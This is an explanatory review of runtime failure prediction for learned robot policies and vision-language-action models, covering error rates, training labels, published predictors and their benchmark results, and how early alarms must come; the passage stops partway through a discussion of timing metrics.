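# Runtime failure prediction for learned robot policies: early stopping, true labels and guarantees

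## What does a failure predictor do for a learned robot policy?

A failure predictor is a model that runs alongside a robot's learned policy and raises an alarm when the robot looks likely to fail at its task. The alarm triggers a backup action, such as landing, holding still or calling a person. A learned policy is a controller that turns sensor readings into robot actions and gets its behaviour from training data or trial and error instead of hand-written rules.

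Learned policies have become much more capable in recent years but still fail often. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a current general-purpose vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. After further training on eight tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a toy mushroom on a plate, the policy failed in 254 of 399 attempts on a real arm. More than half of those failures were bad grasps. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates between 48.4% and 80.4% for four recent policies in simulation. Some of these figures come from deliberately hard conditions, because researchers need failures to study. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, blocked part of the camera's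 view in half the episodes of one simulated benchmark because the policies rarely failed otherwise.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a stop. The environment is everything outside the robot that varies from one rollout to the next. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, a 2022 Princeton study by Farid, Snyder and colleagues, the environment is the arrangement of obstacles around a drone or the mugs in front of a robot arm. At each time step, their predictor takes recent sensor readings and outputs 0 if it predicts that the rollout will succeed or 1 if it predicts that it will fail. They treat the policy as a black box, so the predictor can be added to an existing policy without retraining, but it does not make the policy better at flying or grasping. It can stop the robot before a crash, but whenever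 it stops a rollout that would have succeeded, the task goes unfinished.

Proving beforehand that a policy is safe, an alternative to predicting failures at runtime, does not suit policies that read camera images. Engineers can write such a proof for a machine whose state is a short list of numbers, such as position and speed, and whose motion follows known equations. They compute which states the machine can reach and check that none is forbidden. But a single image for the robot arm described below has 100 by 150 pixels with colour and depth, which makes 60,000 numbers. Engineers would need to model which image the camera produces for every possible arrangement of objects, then trace each image through the policy's neural network. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How safe am I given what I see?*, study whether a racing car will stay on the track for the next few seconds, given only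 an image. They point out that the usual model of the system's motion is unavailable in this case, and that earlier methods assumed someone knew the car's true starting state.

An image can also leave out an obstacle hidden behind another one. The same image can then come before a safe flight or a crash, and it is impossible to predict which from the image and the policy alone.

The remaining evidence is statistical. Researchers run the policy in many sampled environments, count how often the predictor errs, and draw conclusions about new environments from the same source. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), sorts safety claims for robot manipulation by whether they rest on formal guarantees, statistical support, or empirical results alone. It finds formal support weak for long tasks in which the robot touches objects. In the survey's terms,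 a failure predictor would be an execution-time mechanism, since it acts while the robot is moving.

### Four outcomes and three error rates

A rollout's true label is whether the policy would have failed if nobody had stopped it. With a predictor running, a rollout can end in four ways, depending on its true label and on whether the predictor raised an alarm.

- **Correct alarm** (true positive): the policy would have failed, and the predictor raised an alarm before the failure.
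- **Correct silence** (true negative): the policy succeeded and no alarm came at any step.
- **False alarm** (false positive): the policy would have succeeded, but the predictor raised at least one alarm.
- **Missed failure** (false negative): the policy failed without a prior alarm.

Whether a prediction counts as correct depends partly on its timing. Farid and colleagues compare the predictor's highest output over all steps before the failure step with the true label, so an alarm that comes after the failure counts as a miss. In a rollout that would succeed, a single mistaken alarm among hundreds of steps makes the whole rollout a false alarm.

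Three rates summarise the errors:

- False positive rate (FPR) = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
- False negative rate (FNR) = missed failures ÷ (missed failures + correct alarms)
- Misclassification error = (false alarms + missed failures) ÷ all rollouts

The three numbers have different denominators, so they can differ widely. Consider a hypothetical set of ten rollouts in which the policy would succeed eight times and fail twice.

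| Rollouts | What the policy would have done | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | succeed | no alarm | correct silence |
| 8 | succeed | alarm | false alarm |
| 9 | fail | alarm before the failure | correct alarm |
| 10 | fail | no alarm | missed failure |

The FPR is 1 in 8 (12.5%), the FNR is 1 in 2 (50%), and the misclassification error is 2 in 10 (20%). A predictor that never raises an alarm would have an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100%, but its misclassification error would also be 20%, because it gets both failures wrong and all eight successes right. Misclassification error alone therefore doesn't distinguish here between a predictor that catches half of the failures and one that catches none.

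Farid and colleagues show that training can produce a useless predictor. In their one-step example, a failure occurs when two random numbers, each between −1 and 1, add up to at least 1, and the predictor sees only one of them. Failures occur 12.5% of the time. Even if the visible number is 0.9, the chance of failure is only 45%, so predicting no failure is still more likely to be correct. The predictor with the lowest possible misclassification error therefore never raises an alarm, and more data would not change that. This is why they also weight missed failures and false alarms separately, which lets a designer make a missed crash count for more than an unnecessary landing.

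An operator who hears an alarm also wants to know how likely it is to be real. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate this probability with Bayes' rule from the FPR, the FNR and the policy's failure rate. In the ten rollouts above, one of the two alarms was real. If the FPR and FNR stay the same but the policy fails only once in fifty rollouts, about one alarm in thirteen is real. A predictor that seems trustworthy on a policy that fails often can therefore give mostly false alarms on one that rarely fails, with the same FPR and FNR.

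### Anomalies, late detection and safety filters

Three other kinds of monitor do related jobs, and the literature does not always keep them apart from failure prediction.

Anomaly detectors learn what normal operation looks like and react to departures from it. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes one trained on images from a policy's normal runs. When new images deviate from these, the robot first pauses, then shifts its position slightly, and finally resets to a safe state. This raised success rates when there were disturbances, such as people interfering with the robot. An anomaly is a reasonable clue that a policy may fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that learned policies are known to fail outside the range of their training data, in part because small errors compound.

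However, a policy can succeed in a room unlike any in its training data, so unusual conditions do not always lead to failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested this on five tasks by changing block sizes, target positions or the starting shape of a rope, and then separating the unusual rollouts that succeeded from those that failed. One novelty detector measured how far the current image was from clusters of images seen in successful runs. It raised false alarms in 76% of the successful rollouts. On a chair-pushing task, it raised its alarms at the very start, and its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 50%, no better than chance.

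Römer and colleagues got better results when their predictor raised an alarm only if the observations were unusual and the policy's proposed actions varied widely. With that rule, it flagged 91% of failures but also 35% of successful rollouts. When either sign was enough to trigger an alarm, it flagged every failure but also 95% of successful rollouts. Requiring both signs therefore reduces the confusion between novelty and failure but doesn't eliminate it.

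Another approach is to ignore novelty that doesn't affect the task. Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, built such a detector for a drone facing wind and changed obstacle densities. Because it needs a handful of trials, it can detect whether conditions have changed for the worse, but not whether the current flight is about to crash.

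Conversely, a policy can fail in entirely typical surroundings if they are hard for it. An anomaly detector fitted to those surroundings then has no anomaly to detect.

Failure detection, unlike prediction, recognises a failure that has already begun. Monitors that use a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress are detectors, and according to Römer and colleagues they raise alarms only once the error is visible. Liu and colleagues explain that the current image is often not enough, because an execution can look normal even when the policy has just proposed an action that will make it fail. The deviation shows only after the arm starts to move. Their monitor therefore scores both the current image and a forecast of what the proposed action will lead to. A warning before the robot acts leaves time to stop, replan, switch to a fallback or ask a person for help.

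A detector can have high accuracy even if its alarms come too late. Römer and colleagues found this with scores that add up over the whole rollout, which recognise failures mostly by their length because failed attempts tend to run until time is up. To rule this out, Podolinsky and colleagues mark a failure time in every failed rollout and count only alarms at or before it. The failure time is the earliest moment when the responsible mistake becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, it is the moment when a human operator would take over, for instance because the robot is stuck.

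A safety filter uses a map of the surroundings and equations for the robot's motion to compute where the next action would lead, and blocks the action if the result is a forbidden state. Control barrier functions and reachability analysis, two standard methods from control theory, belong to this group. Kim and colleagues call such tools rigorous "under modeled dynamics", so that rigor depends on the motion model. Farid and colleagues object that the methods work for systems with few state variables and need explicit limits on uncertainty, such as a bound on motor noise or a minimum distance between obstacles, which are often unrealistic to state for real surroundings. Where a good map and a good motion model exist, a filter is the stronger tool because it can exclude a collision within the model. A failure predictor needs no map or motion model, and it can cover failures that are hard to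 define as a forbidden region, such as a mug slipping out of the gripper. However, it offers only an error rate over many environments, so any single alarm or missing alarm may be wrong.

### A drone and a grasping arm

Farid and colleagues tested their predictors on two robots that are simple enough to serve as running examples.

The drone is a Parrot Swing, a small aircraft that can take off vertically, hover and fly like an aeroplane. It has to fly through a field of obstacles. The policy takes a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, and picks one manoeuvre from a fixed set recorded on the real aircraft. The depth images are artificial. A motion-capture system locates the drone and the obstacles, and software computes what an onboard camera would record. The policy and the predictor get no other information about the surroundings. Any collision counts as a failure. After an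 alarm, the drone stops and lands.

The researchers flew it in two settings. In the standard setting, obstacles stand at random positions and the manoeuvres are mostly straight. The policy fails in 25.3% of simulated rollouts. In the occluded setting, the researchers place obstacles at random, then add more only in spots hidden behind the first ones. The policy chooses a curved path from the image at the starting point, so the path may contain an obstacle that was not visible in that image. It fails in 51.4% of rollouts. The predictor has an advantage over the policy here because it receives new images during the flight, when hidden obstacles can come into view.

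The other robot is a Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints and a colour-and-depth camera on its wrist. The arm has to lift one of three mugs off a table. It moves towards a mug in five steps and closes the gripper on the last step. A rollout counts as a failure if the mug does not leave the table, or if the gripper presses on it with more than 20 newtons before the grasp, as happens when a finger comes down on the rim. In simulation, the researchers use 50 digital mug shapes, scale them to diameters between 8 and 12 cm, and give them random colours and positions.

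To test the predictor on policies of different quality, Farid and colleagues saved the arm's policy at three stages of training and labelled the versions High, Medium and Low. The paper's text gives their failure rates as 11.8%, 22.1% and 46.6%, but its results table gives 12.4%, 22.3% and 48.5%. The table's values are the better choice because they appear beside the predictor's error rates for the same policies. They also better fit the paper's closing remark that its policies succeed up to 87.5% of the time, which implies a failure rate of 12.5%.

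| Robot and setting | What varies between rollouts | What counts as failure | Policy failure rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | random obstacles | collision | 25.3% |
| Drone, occluded | random obstacles, with others hidden behind them | collision | 51.4% |
| Arm, High policy | shape, size, colour and position of mugs | no lift, or more than 20 N before the grasp | 12.4% |
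| Arm, Medium policy | as above | as above | 22.3% |
| Arm, Low policy | as above | as above | 48.5% |

The last column also gives a baseline for the predictors. A predictor that never raises an alarm has a misclassification error equal to the policy's failure rate, so with the High policy a predictor needs an error below 12.4% to do better than that. In the occluded drone setting, always raising an alarm gives a lower error than never raising one, so the error to beat is 48.6%.

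When an alarm makes the drone land, the rollout ends, and nobody sees whether the drone would have crashed. Without that true label, nobody can tell whether the alarm was correct, and all three error rates depend on knowing this.

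## What does the predictor look at, and how is it trained?

Researchers who collect training data for a failure predictor let the robot finish every rollout, so each one has a true label. The predictor is then trained to predict that label from the sensor readings that came before. Published designs differ in whether their input is camera images, the policy's internal activations or the actions it proposes, and in whether they need failed rollouts. A failure does no damage in a simulator, but on a real arm it can break the gripper, and some kinds of failure may never occur during data collection.

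### Learning from successes and failures

Both of Farid and colleagues' predictors are image classifiers. The drone's predictor receives a new depth image twenty times a second and stacks the four most recent ones, so its input contains motion as well as distance. Its last layer outputs the probabilities of later failure and of success, and the predictor raises an alarm whenever failure is more likely. The arm's predictor does the same with the colour-and-depth image from the wrist camera. The researchers train it on only the last three of the arm's five steps because the gripper does not reach the mug in the first two.

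To train the predictor, the researchers ran the drone's policy in 20,000 simulated environments and the arm's in 10,000. The standard drone policy crashes about a quarter of the time, so it would crash in roughly 5,000 of these runs, while the best arm policy would fail to grasp the object in about 1,200. The researchers use half of the environments (10,000 for the drone, 5,000 for the arm) for a first fit, which produces a probability distribution over network weights instead of a single network. They use the other half for the final fit, which adds a penalty to the training objective for moving away from the first distribution. The error guarantee relies on keeping the two halves separate. For each test environment, the researchers draw one set of weights from the final distribution and keep it fixed.

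The error that matters is a whole rollout with a false alarm or a missed failure. It jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so training uses a smooth substitute that scores every time step:

loss = −(1/T) · Σⱼ [ ω · yⱼ₊ₖ · log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ₊ₖ) · log(1 − pⱼ) ]

Here T is the number of steps, pⱼ is the predicted probability of failure at step j, and yⱼ₊ₖ is 1 if the policy has failed by step j + k and 0 otherwise. When step j + k would fall after the end of the rollout, the loss uses the last step's label. The paper prints the formula without the leading minus sign, but its algorithm minimises the loss, so the sign is needed. The shift by k trains the predictor to anticipate failures in the near future. With k = 10, drone images from half a second before a crash are already labelled "failure". The weight ω lets a designer penalise missed failures more heavily than false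 alarms.

This design needs no access to the policy's internals, but it does need a simulator that resembles the real surroundings and a policy that fails often enough to supply examples. Its weakness is that it sees only four images at a time. At 20 Hz these span 0.15 seconds, so a failure that builds up slowly, such as a robot repeating the same useless movement, can look normal in every snippet. The drone's predictor also has no evidence to use if an obstacle stays hidden until it is too late to brake. Farid and colleagues suggest transformers or long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) for longer tasks. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next.

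*SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, uses such a network for VLAs but gives it a different input, the VLA's activations. These are the long lists of numbers a VLA computes while turning images and an instruction into an action. The SAFE detector takes the activations of the last layer before the action is produced. The idea came from running a VLA on LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks, and plotting its activations in two dimensions. Failing rollouts from different tasks landed in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". A shared region matters because a VLA may receive any instruction, and nobody can collect failures for each one in advance. In the paper's example, however, the activations enter the zone when the robot drops a pot, so the plot is better evidence for detecting failures than for predicting them.

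*SAFE* comes in two versions. One feeds the activations into an LSTM and maps its output to a failure score between 0 and 1. The other uses a plain feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) to give each step a value between 0 and 1, then sums these over the rollout. That sum can only grow, so long rollouts get high scores regardless of what happens in them. A threshold that varies over the rollout partly corrects for this.

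The researchers trained both versions on seven of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on the other three, then ran a similar test on a second benchmark, SimplerEnv. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random failed rollout gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, the MLP version reached 78.0% on unseen tasks. The best competing method, which measures how far the activations lie from stored examples, reached 73.9%. SAFE led clearly with the OpenVLA policy and on SimplerEnv, but some competitors did slightly better with the two other policies on LIBERO-10. The measure doesn't take into account when a score rises, so it cannot show whether an alarm would have come before the failure.

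Podolinsky and colleagues built their predictor, VLA-TuG, with that question in mind. They take activations from a middle layer of the VLA. For each policy step they average the activations belonging to the outside camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then join the three averages into one list of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM with 256 units processes these lists step by step. Three small networks share its output:

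- one gives the failure score;
- one names the kind of failure, out of ten, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object;
- one matches a short text description of what the robot is doing, and serves only to shape the training.

The two extra outputs did not consistently improve detection. The predictor is also only modestly good at naming the kind of failure. On skills absent from training, its first guess was right 20.3% of the time, averaged over the kinds of failure, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. The right answer was among its top three guesses 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for random guessing.

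VLA-TuG has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the VLA's size. On the LIBERO-X benchmark, the policy computes new actions every 400 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics card. Training takes about seven seconds, so an operator can repeat it whenever the policy changes.

Predictors of this type need access to the policy's activations, so they can't be used with a VLA that its maker offers only as a remote service. They also need failed rollouts, though far fewer than Farid and colleagues used. The whole LIBERO-X set has 2,180 rollouts, 1,258 of them failures. Podolinsky and colleagues count Hide-and-Seek, a 2026 method by Park, Li and colleagues, in the same family because it also uses the policy's internal representations. These predictors are most likely to miss failures that look unlike any in the training set.

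### Learning from successes only

Römer and colleagues use no failure data. They argue that provoking failures endangers the robot and its surroundings, and that robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Their predictor, FIPER, needs 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot.

FIPER works with generative policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of future actions called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the policy produces a new chunk. Because each chunk starts from new random noise, the same image can yield different chunks. FIPER computes two scores at every policy step, one from the images and one from the chunks.

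The image score measures novelty with a technique named random network distillation. Two neural networks receive the policy's own encoding of the current observation, Oₜ. One of them, g, has random weights that never change. The other, f, learns to reproduce g's output on observations from successful rollouts. On familiar observations the two outputs are close, and on unfamiliar ones they drift apart, so the distance between them serves as the score:

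novelty(t) = ‖ f(Oₜ) − g(Oₜ) ‖

The encoding comes from the policy, so the score mainly reflects what the policy extracts from the image. Using this encoding also means that ten rollouts are enough to train f, because f does not have to learn to process images from scratch.

For the action score, FIPER asks the policy for a whole batch of chunks from the same observation, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. It divides space into cells and, for each future step i in the chunk, counts what share p(c) of the batch would put the gripper in cell c. It then computes the entropy of these shares and adds it up over the H steps of the chunk:

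entropy(t) = Σᵢ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = − Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because a good policy may have several good options. Suppose half of the sampled actions pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. With cells 5 cm wide, the samples fill two cells equally and the entropy is 1 bit. If they instead spread evenly over the 20 cm between those two paths, they fill four cells and the entropy rises to 2 bits, although the variance is only about a third as large. The evenly spread samples are more worrying because many of them run into the obstacle.

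Neither score triggers an alarm from a single step. FIPER adds up the last w values of each score and compares each sum with its own threshold, which comes from successful rollouts. The alarm follows only if both sums are too high at the same time:

alarm(t) = 1 if novelty summed over the last w₁ steps > γ₁ and entropy summed over the last w₂ steps > γ₂

Römer and colleagues found that judging by single steps flags most of the successful rollouts, because one odd image is enough to trigger an alarm. Adding up scores from the start of the rollout delays alarms. The sliding window is meant as a compromise, but they chose long windows of 25 and 50 policy steps. The chair-pushing rollouts last at most 22 steps, so on that task both windows cover everything since the start.

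Two other methods that train only on successes served as the main comparisons. FAIL-Detect, by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), uses only the observations. It learns a transformation from random noise to the encodings seen in successful rollouts. At runtime it applies the transformation backwards to the current encoding and measures how far the result lies from typical noise. This score is called logpZO. STAC, by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), uses only the actions. Consecutive action chunks overlap in time, so STAC compares the batch of plans the policy made for the overlapping period one step ago with the batch it makes now. If the two batches differ a lot, step after step, the behaviour is erratic.

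When a policy settles on one of two good options, its plans before and after that moment differ even though nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues found that STAC tends to score such moments as uncertain. STAC can also miss a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, because its successive plans still agree. Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing.

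The test covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two on real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). Accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Task | Test rollouts | FIPER | Entropy alone | Novelty alone | STAC | logpZO |
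|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| T-shape | 300 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Chair | 20 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

FIPER's average of 0.78 beats the best baseline's 0.69, and its alarms came earlier than those of STAC and logpZO. Most of the gain comes from the entropy score. Nearly all of the test rollouts are in simulation, where adding the novelty score changes the accuracy by at most 0.01. The novelty score helps much more on the chair task, but that result comes from only 20 rollouts. The researchers chose each method's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so the comparison is fair, but all of the methods may do worse on a new task.

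Requiring both signs cuts false alarms from 95% of successful rollouts to 35%. Those figures and the 0.78 come from time-varying thresholds, which Römer and colleagues' bound on false alarms does not cover. With a stricter, constant threshold, requiring both signs raises false alarms on 13% of successful rollouts but catches only 59% of failures, while accepting either sign catches 93% of failures but raises false alarms on 57% of successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues recommend accepting either sign, with a constant threshold, when a failure could hurt someone.

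FIPER does not need examples of failure, but it needs access to the policy's image encoder and enough computing power to sample dozens or hundreds of action chunks at every step. Römer and colleagues warn that this could be difficult on some mobile robots. STAC also needs extra computation at each step. Podolinsky and colleagues found that generating and comparing ten plans took 21 milliseconds per step.

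FIPER raises an alarm only when both signs are present, so it misses failures that show just one. It raises no alarm if the surroundings look familiar, however much the sampled actions disagree, or if the surroundings are new but the samples all agree on the same bad action. On the sorting task, it missed a quarter of the failures.

It is also unclear how well novelty scores would carry over to VLAs, since Römer and colleagues tested only policies trained for a single task. A VLA is supposed to handle new instructions, so novelty is part of its normal operation. *SAFE* tests two novelty scores on VLAs, and both did worse on new tasks than on tasks whose rollouts they had trained on. Random network distillation fell from 74.6% to 65.9%, and logpZO fell from 79.7% to 71.0%.

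### Forecasting where the proposed action leads

Entropy and plan consistency measure whether the policy's sampled actions agree with each other. If every sample reaches for the wrong mug, both failure scores stay low.

ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues, can still detect this case because it also scores a forecast of the proposed action's outcome. Podolinsky and colleagues mention a related 2026 system, CheckVLA, for robots that move around while handling objects. CheckVLA uses a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action.

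A monitor that checks forecasts also needs those forecasts to be good. The model that produces them must have learned how the robot's actions change the scene, and it must run after an action is proposed and before the robot executes it. The monitor inherits the model's errors. A forecast may show the gripper holding the mug securely when the real mug has a slippery handle, and it will miss a mistake whose consequences appear only after the forecast ends. Novelty and entropy scores do not have this weakness because they do not depend on predicting what the action will do.

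### Which steps of a failed rollout count as failing?

SAFE and VLA-TuG train on individual time steps, so each step needs its own label, but a label for a whole rollout records only that the attempt failed. A robot might reach for a toy mushroom, miss it after five seconds and grope around until time runs out at twenty, so that three quarters of the rollout comes after the mistake. If every step is labelled as failing, the network mostly learns to recognize attempts that have already failed, which is no use for a warning.

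To test this, Podolinsky and colleagues needed the moment of failure in every failed rollout, which they got from Gemini, a commercial AI model that can process video. Gemini first processed the whole recording to find the kind of failure and a rough time, then a slowed-down clip around that time to pick a single frame. This cost about one cent per failed rollout.

They then trained the same network with four labelling schemes. All four label every step of a successful rollout as fine. They differ in how they label failed rollouts, as described below with results on LIBERO-X tasks not seen in training.

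| Scheme | Steps that count as failing | Steps that count as fine | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | all up to the failure; later steps left out | none | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Onset | the last 2.4 s before the failure; later steps left out | all earlier ones | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Post-onset | the last 2.4 s before the failure and all later ones | all earlier ones | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
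| Trajectory | all | none | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |

The numbers measure early detection as the percentage of failures that the predictor flags at or before the failure time, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect predictor scores 100. One that raises alarms at random in the first step scores 20, because it flags failures and successes equally often. In the column headings, a new combination combines familiar skills, objects and positions in a new way, while a new skill is a kind of movement, such as pushing a button, that was missing from the training tasks.

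Pre-onset labelling does best in all three columns, though only barely on new tasks. Leaving out the steps after the failure helps, as Podolinsky and colleagues expected. Onset labelling does worse, which is more surprising, since it singles out the seconds just before the failure. One likely reason is that many failures begin long before they become apparent. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object, and onset labelling counts the steps in which it was already heading there as fine. Farid and colleagues' training loss works much like onset labelling, with k as the window length. That is more reasonable for a drone, whose path can be clear until shortly before the crash.

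Pre-onset labelling is also flawed, because it marks even the first step of a failed rollout as failing, when nothing may have gone wrong yet. If two rollouts begin with nearly the same image but end differently, the network gets opposite labels for nearly the same input. At best, it can learn how often such beginnings end in failure. Some early alarms may therefore reflect a difficult task rather than a developing mistake, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

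The advantage is also less clear outside LIBERO-X. On LIBERO-10 with the policy π0.5, trajectory labels scored 52.0 on unseen tasks and pre-onset labels scored 47.9, but the results varied so much with the choice of held-out tasks that neither is reliably better.

The table below compares VLA-TuG with other methods on unseen tasks, using pre-onset labels. The measure is the same, and the highest value in each row is in bold.

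| Benchmark and policy | VLA-TuG | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, MLP | STAC | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | **47.9** | 34.9 | 39.9 | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4 | **51.2** | 39.2 | 17.5 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | **42.3** | 28.0 | 20.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | **47.0** | 41.2 | 46.2 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | **39.0** | 30.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 19.6 |
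| Real arm | **25.8** | 25.1 | 20.2 | – | – |

VLA-TuG scores highest in four of the six settings. Its improvement of "up to 30%" over the strongest learned baseline is for new skills, where it scores 39.0 and SAFE's LSTM version scores 30.1. For new combinations, the paper reports a 14% margin over the LSTM version, but SAFE's MLP version is only 0.8 points behind VLA-TuG. Both versions of SAFE outperform VLA-TuG on new LIBERO-X tasks, and the LSTM version also does so on LIBERO-10 with the GR00T policy.

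On the real arm, no method does much better than random alarms. VLA-TuG leads by 0.7 points, but scores vary by more than ten points between runs, and moving the failure times one second later puts SAFE's LSTM version ahead. On LIBERO-X, the same shift doesn't change VLA-TuG's rank, so small errors in Gemini's timing should not matter much there.

VLA-TuG's lead seems to come more from its labels than from its network. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained their own network with SAFE's trajectory labels, it scored 31.3 on new combinations and 21.6 on new skills. SAFE's LSTM version scored 41.2 and 30.1 with the same labels.

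On tasks seen in training, a much simpler method often performs about as well as more complex ones. It checks whether the current activations are closer to those of earlier failures or earlier successes, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each group spreads. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, it scored 85.7 on familiar tasks, compared with 75.1 for VLA-TuG, but it dropped to 15.9 on new skills in LIBERO-X. This method may be enough for a robot that repeats a few known tasks, if its operators have recorded enough failures of those tasks.

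FailureSpot, by Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), is designed to get labels for individual steps without marking a failure time in every rollout. As Podolinsky and colleagues describe it, the detector first trains on rough targets computed from the consistency and size of the actions, then on exact failure times for only the 15% of rollouts about which it is most uncertain. In the comparison, it did well on LIBERO-10 with GR00T but performed close to random alarms on new tasks and new skills in LIBERO-X. The comparison may be unfair to the method, because its code was not public and Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild it from the paper. FailureSpot saves the most where people have to watch the recordings and mark failures by hand, and saves little where marking a rollout costs one cent.

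## How early must the alarm come, and what happens after the stop?

### The braking deadline

How early an alarm must come depends mainly on how long the robot takes to stop. Farid and colleagues put this at about 0.5 seconds for their drone. The predictor gets a new image every 0.05 seconds, so they require it to predict a collision ten frames ahead.

Ten frames, or half a second, before impact is a cautious deadline. At that point, a drone flying at speed v is 0.5·v from the obstacle. If it brakes at a constant rate and stops in half a second, it covers only half that distance. Under this assumption, an alarm five frames before impact would be just in time. The other five frames leave time for computation, a slow start to the braking, or an obstacle that appears between two frames. An alarm one frame before impact is far too late, because the drone would still hit the obstacle at about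 89% of its original speed.

If the predictor needs the obstacle in all four of its latest images to detect the motion, the obstacle must come into view even earlier, 13 frames (0.65 seconds) before impact.

Farid and colleagues' error measure does not include this deadline, so an alarm one frame before the failure counts as correct. Their training loss can allow for braking, because it uses labels shifted by k steps, but they mention "different values" of k without saying which they used for each result. With k = 10, the drone's predictor would have learned to raise the alarm in time to brake, whereas with k = 0 it would have learned to recognise the crash itself. Training would then have penalised it for raising an alarm while the drone could still stop.

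Even with k = 10, the shift affects only training. The guarantee covers the unshifted error, so it limits how often a failure comes without any prior alarm. The share of crashes that the drone cannot avoid may be higher, because some alarms may come too late. A stricter measure would accept only alarms at least ten frames before the failure. The proof would still hold for this measure, because it requires only one error value between 0 and 1 for each rollout. The error rate could only go up, since some alarms that now count as correct would become missed failures.

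In the 30 real flights, the predictor raised eleven correct alarms, and Farid and colleagues report no crash due to a missed failure. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't give the lead time of any alarm, and eleven alarms are too few to rule out that one in five comes too late.

For the grasping arm, the deadline is a step rather than a number of seconds. In one trial shown in the paper, the predictor raised its alarm only at the last of the five steps, and a gripper finger then hit the rim of the mug. Such an alarm can still be early enough if the arm waits for the prediction before starting the last movement. The researchers did not test this, because they let the arm continue after every alarm.

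Predictors for VLAs have a further delay because they get new information only when the policy computes new actions. On LIBERO-X this happens every 0.4 seconds, which is as long as eight of the drone's frames, so a mistake that becomes visible just after one reading goes unnoticed until the next.

Smoothing a score to avoid false alarms also delays real ones. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores that need no failure data. The first measures how far the VLA's last-layer activations lie from those on its training data. The second measures how much two successive plans differ over the period they both cover. The second score is a running average that gives the newest value 10% weight, so after a sudden, lasting jump it takes seven policy calls to register half of it. The activation score needs no smoothing and tends to raise alarms earlier, but less accurately.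 VLA-FAIL raises an alarm as soon as either score crosses its threshold.

A slow monitor can itself cause failures. Seligmann and colleagues warn that extra computing time can disturb the robot's control and push it into unfamiliar states. Their monitor adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to a policy call that takes 77 to 136 milliseconds.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

Accuracy alone favours a predictor that raises no alarm until the end of the rollout, when the outcome is obvious. Researchers have proposed several measures that take timing into account, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Four rollouts fail and four succeed. The time limit is 100 steps, every failure occurs at step 50, and the successful rollouts finish before the limit. Three predictors watch these rollouts:

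- Predictor A raises alarms at steps 20, 30 and 40 in three of the failed rollouts, misses the fourth failure, and raises one false alarm.
- Predictor B raises an alarm at step 100 if the robot has not finished by then.
- Predictor C raises an alarm at the start of every rollout.

Normalised detection time is the step of the first alarm divided by the maximum number of steps. Römer and colleagues average it over the failures that the predictor caught. For predictor A it is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.30. Predictor C scores 0, the best possible value, although its alarms carry no information.

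Römer and colleagues therefore introduced timestep-wise accuracy, which combines earliness with correctness. It works like their balanced accuracy, but a caught failure counts as 1 minus its detection time instead of 1:

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ · (average credit per failure + share of successes without an alarm)

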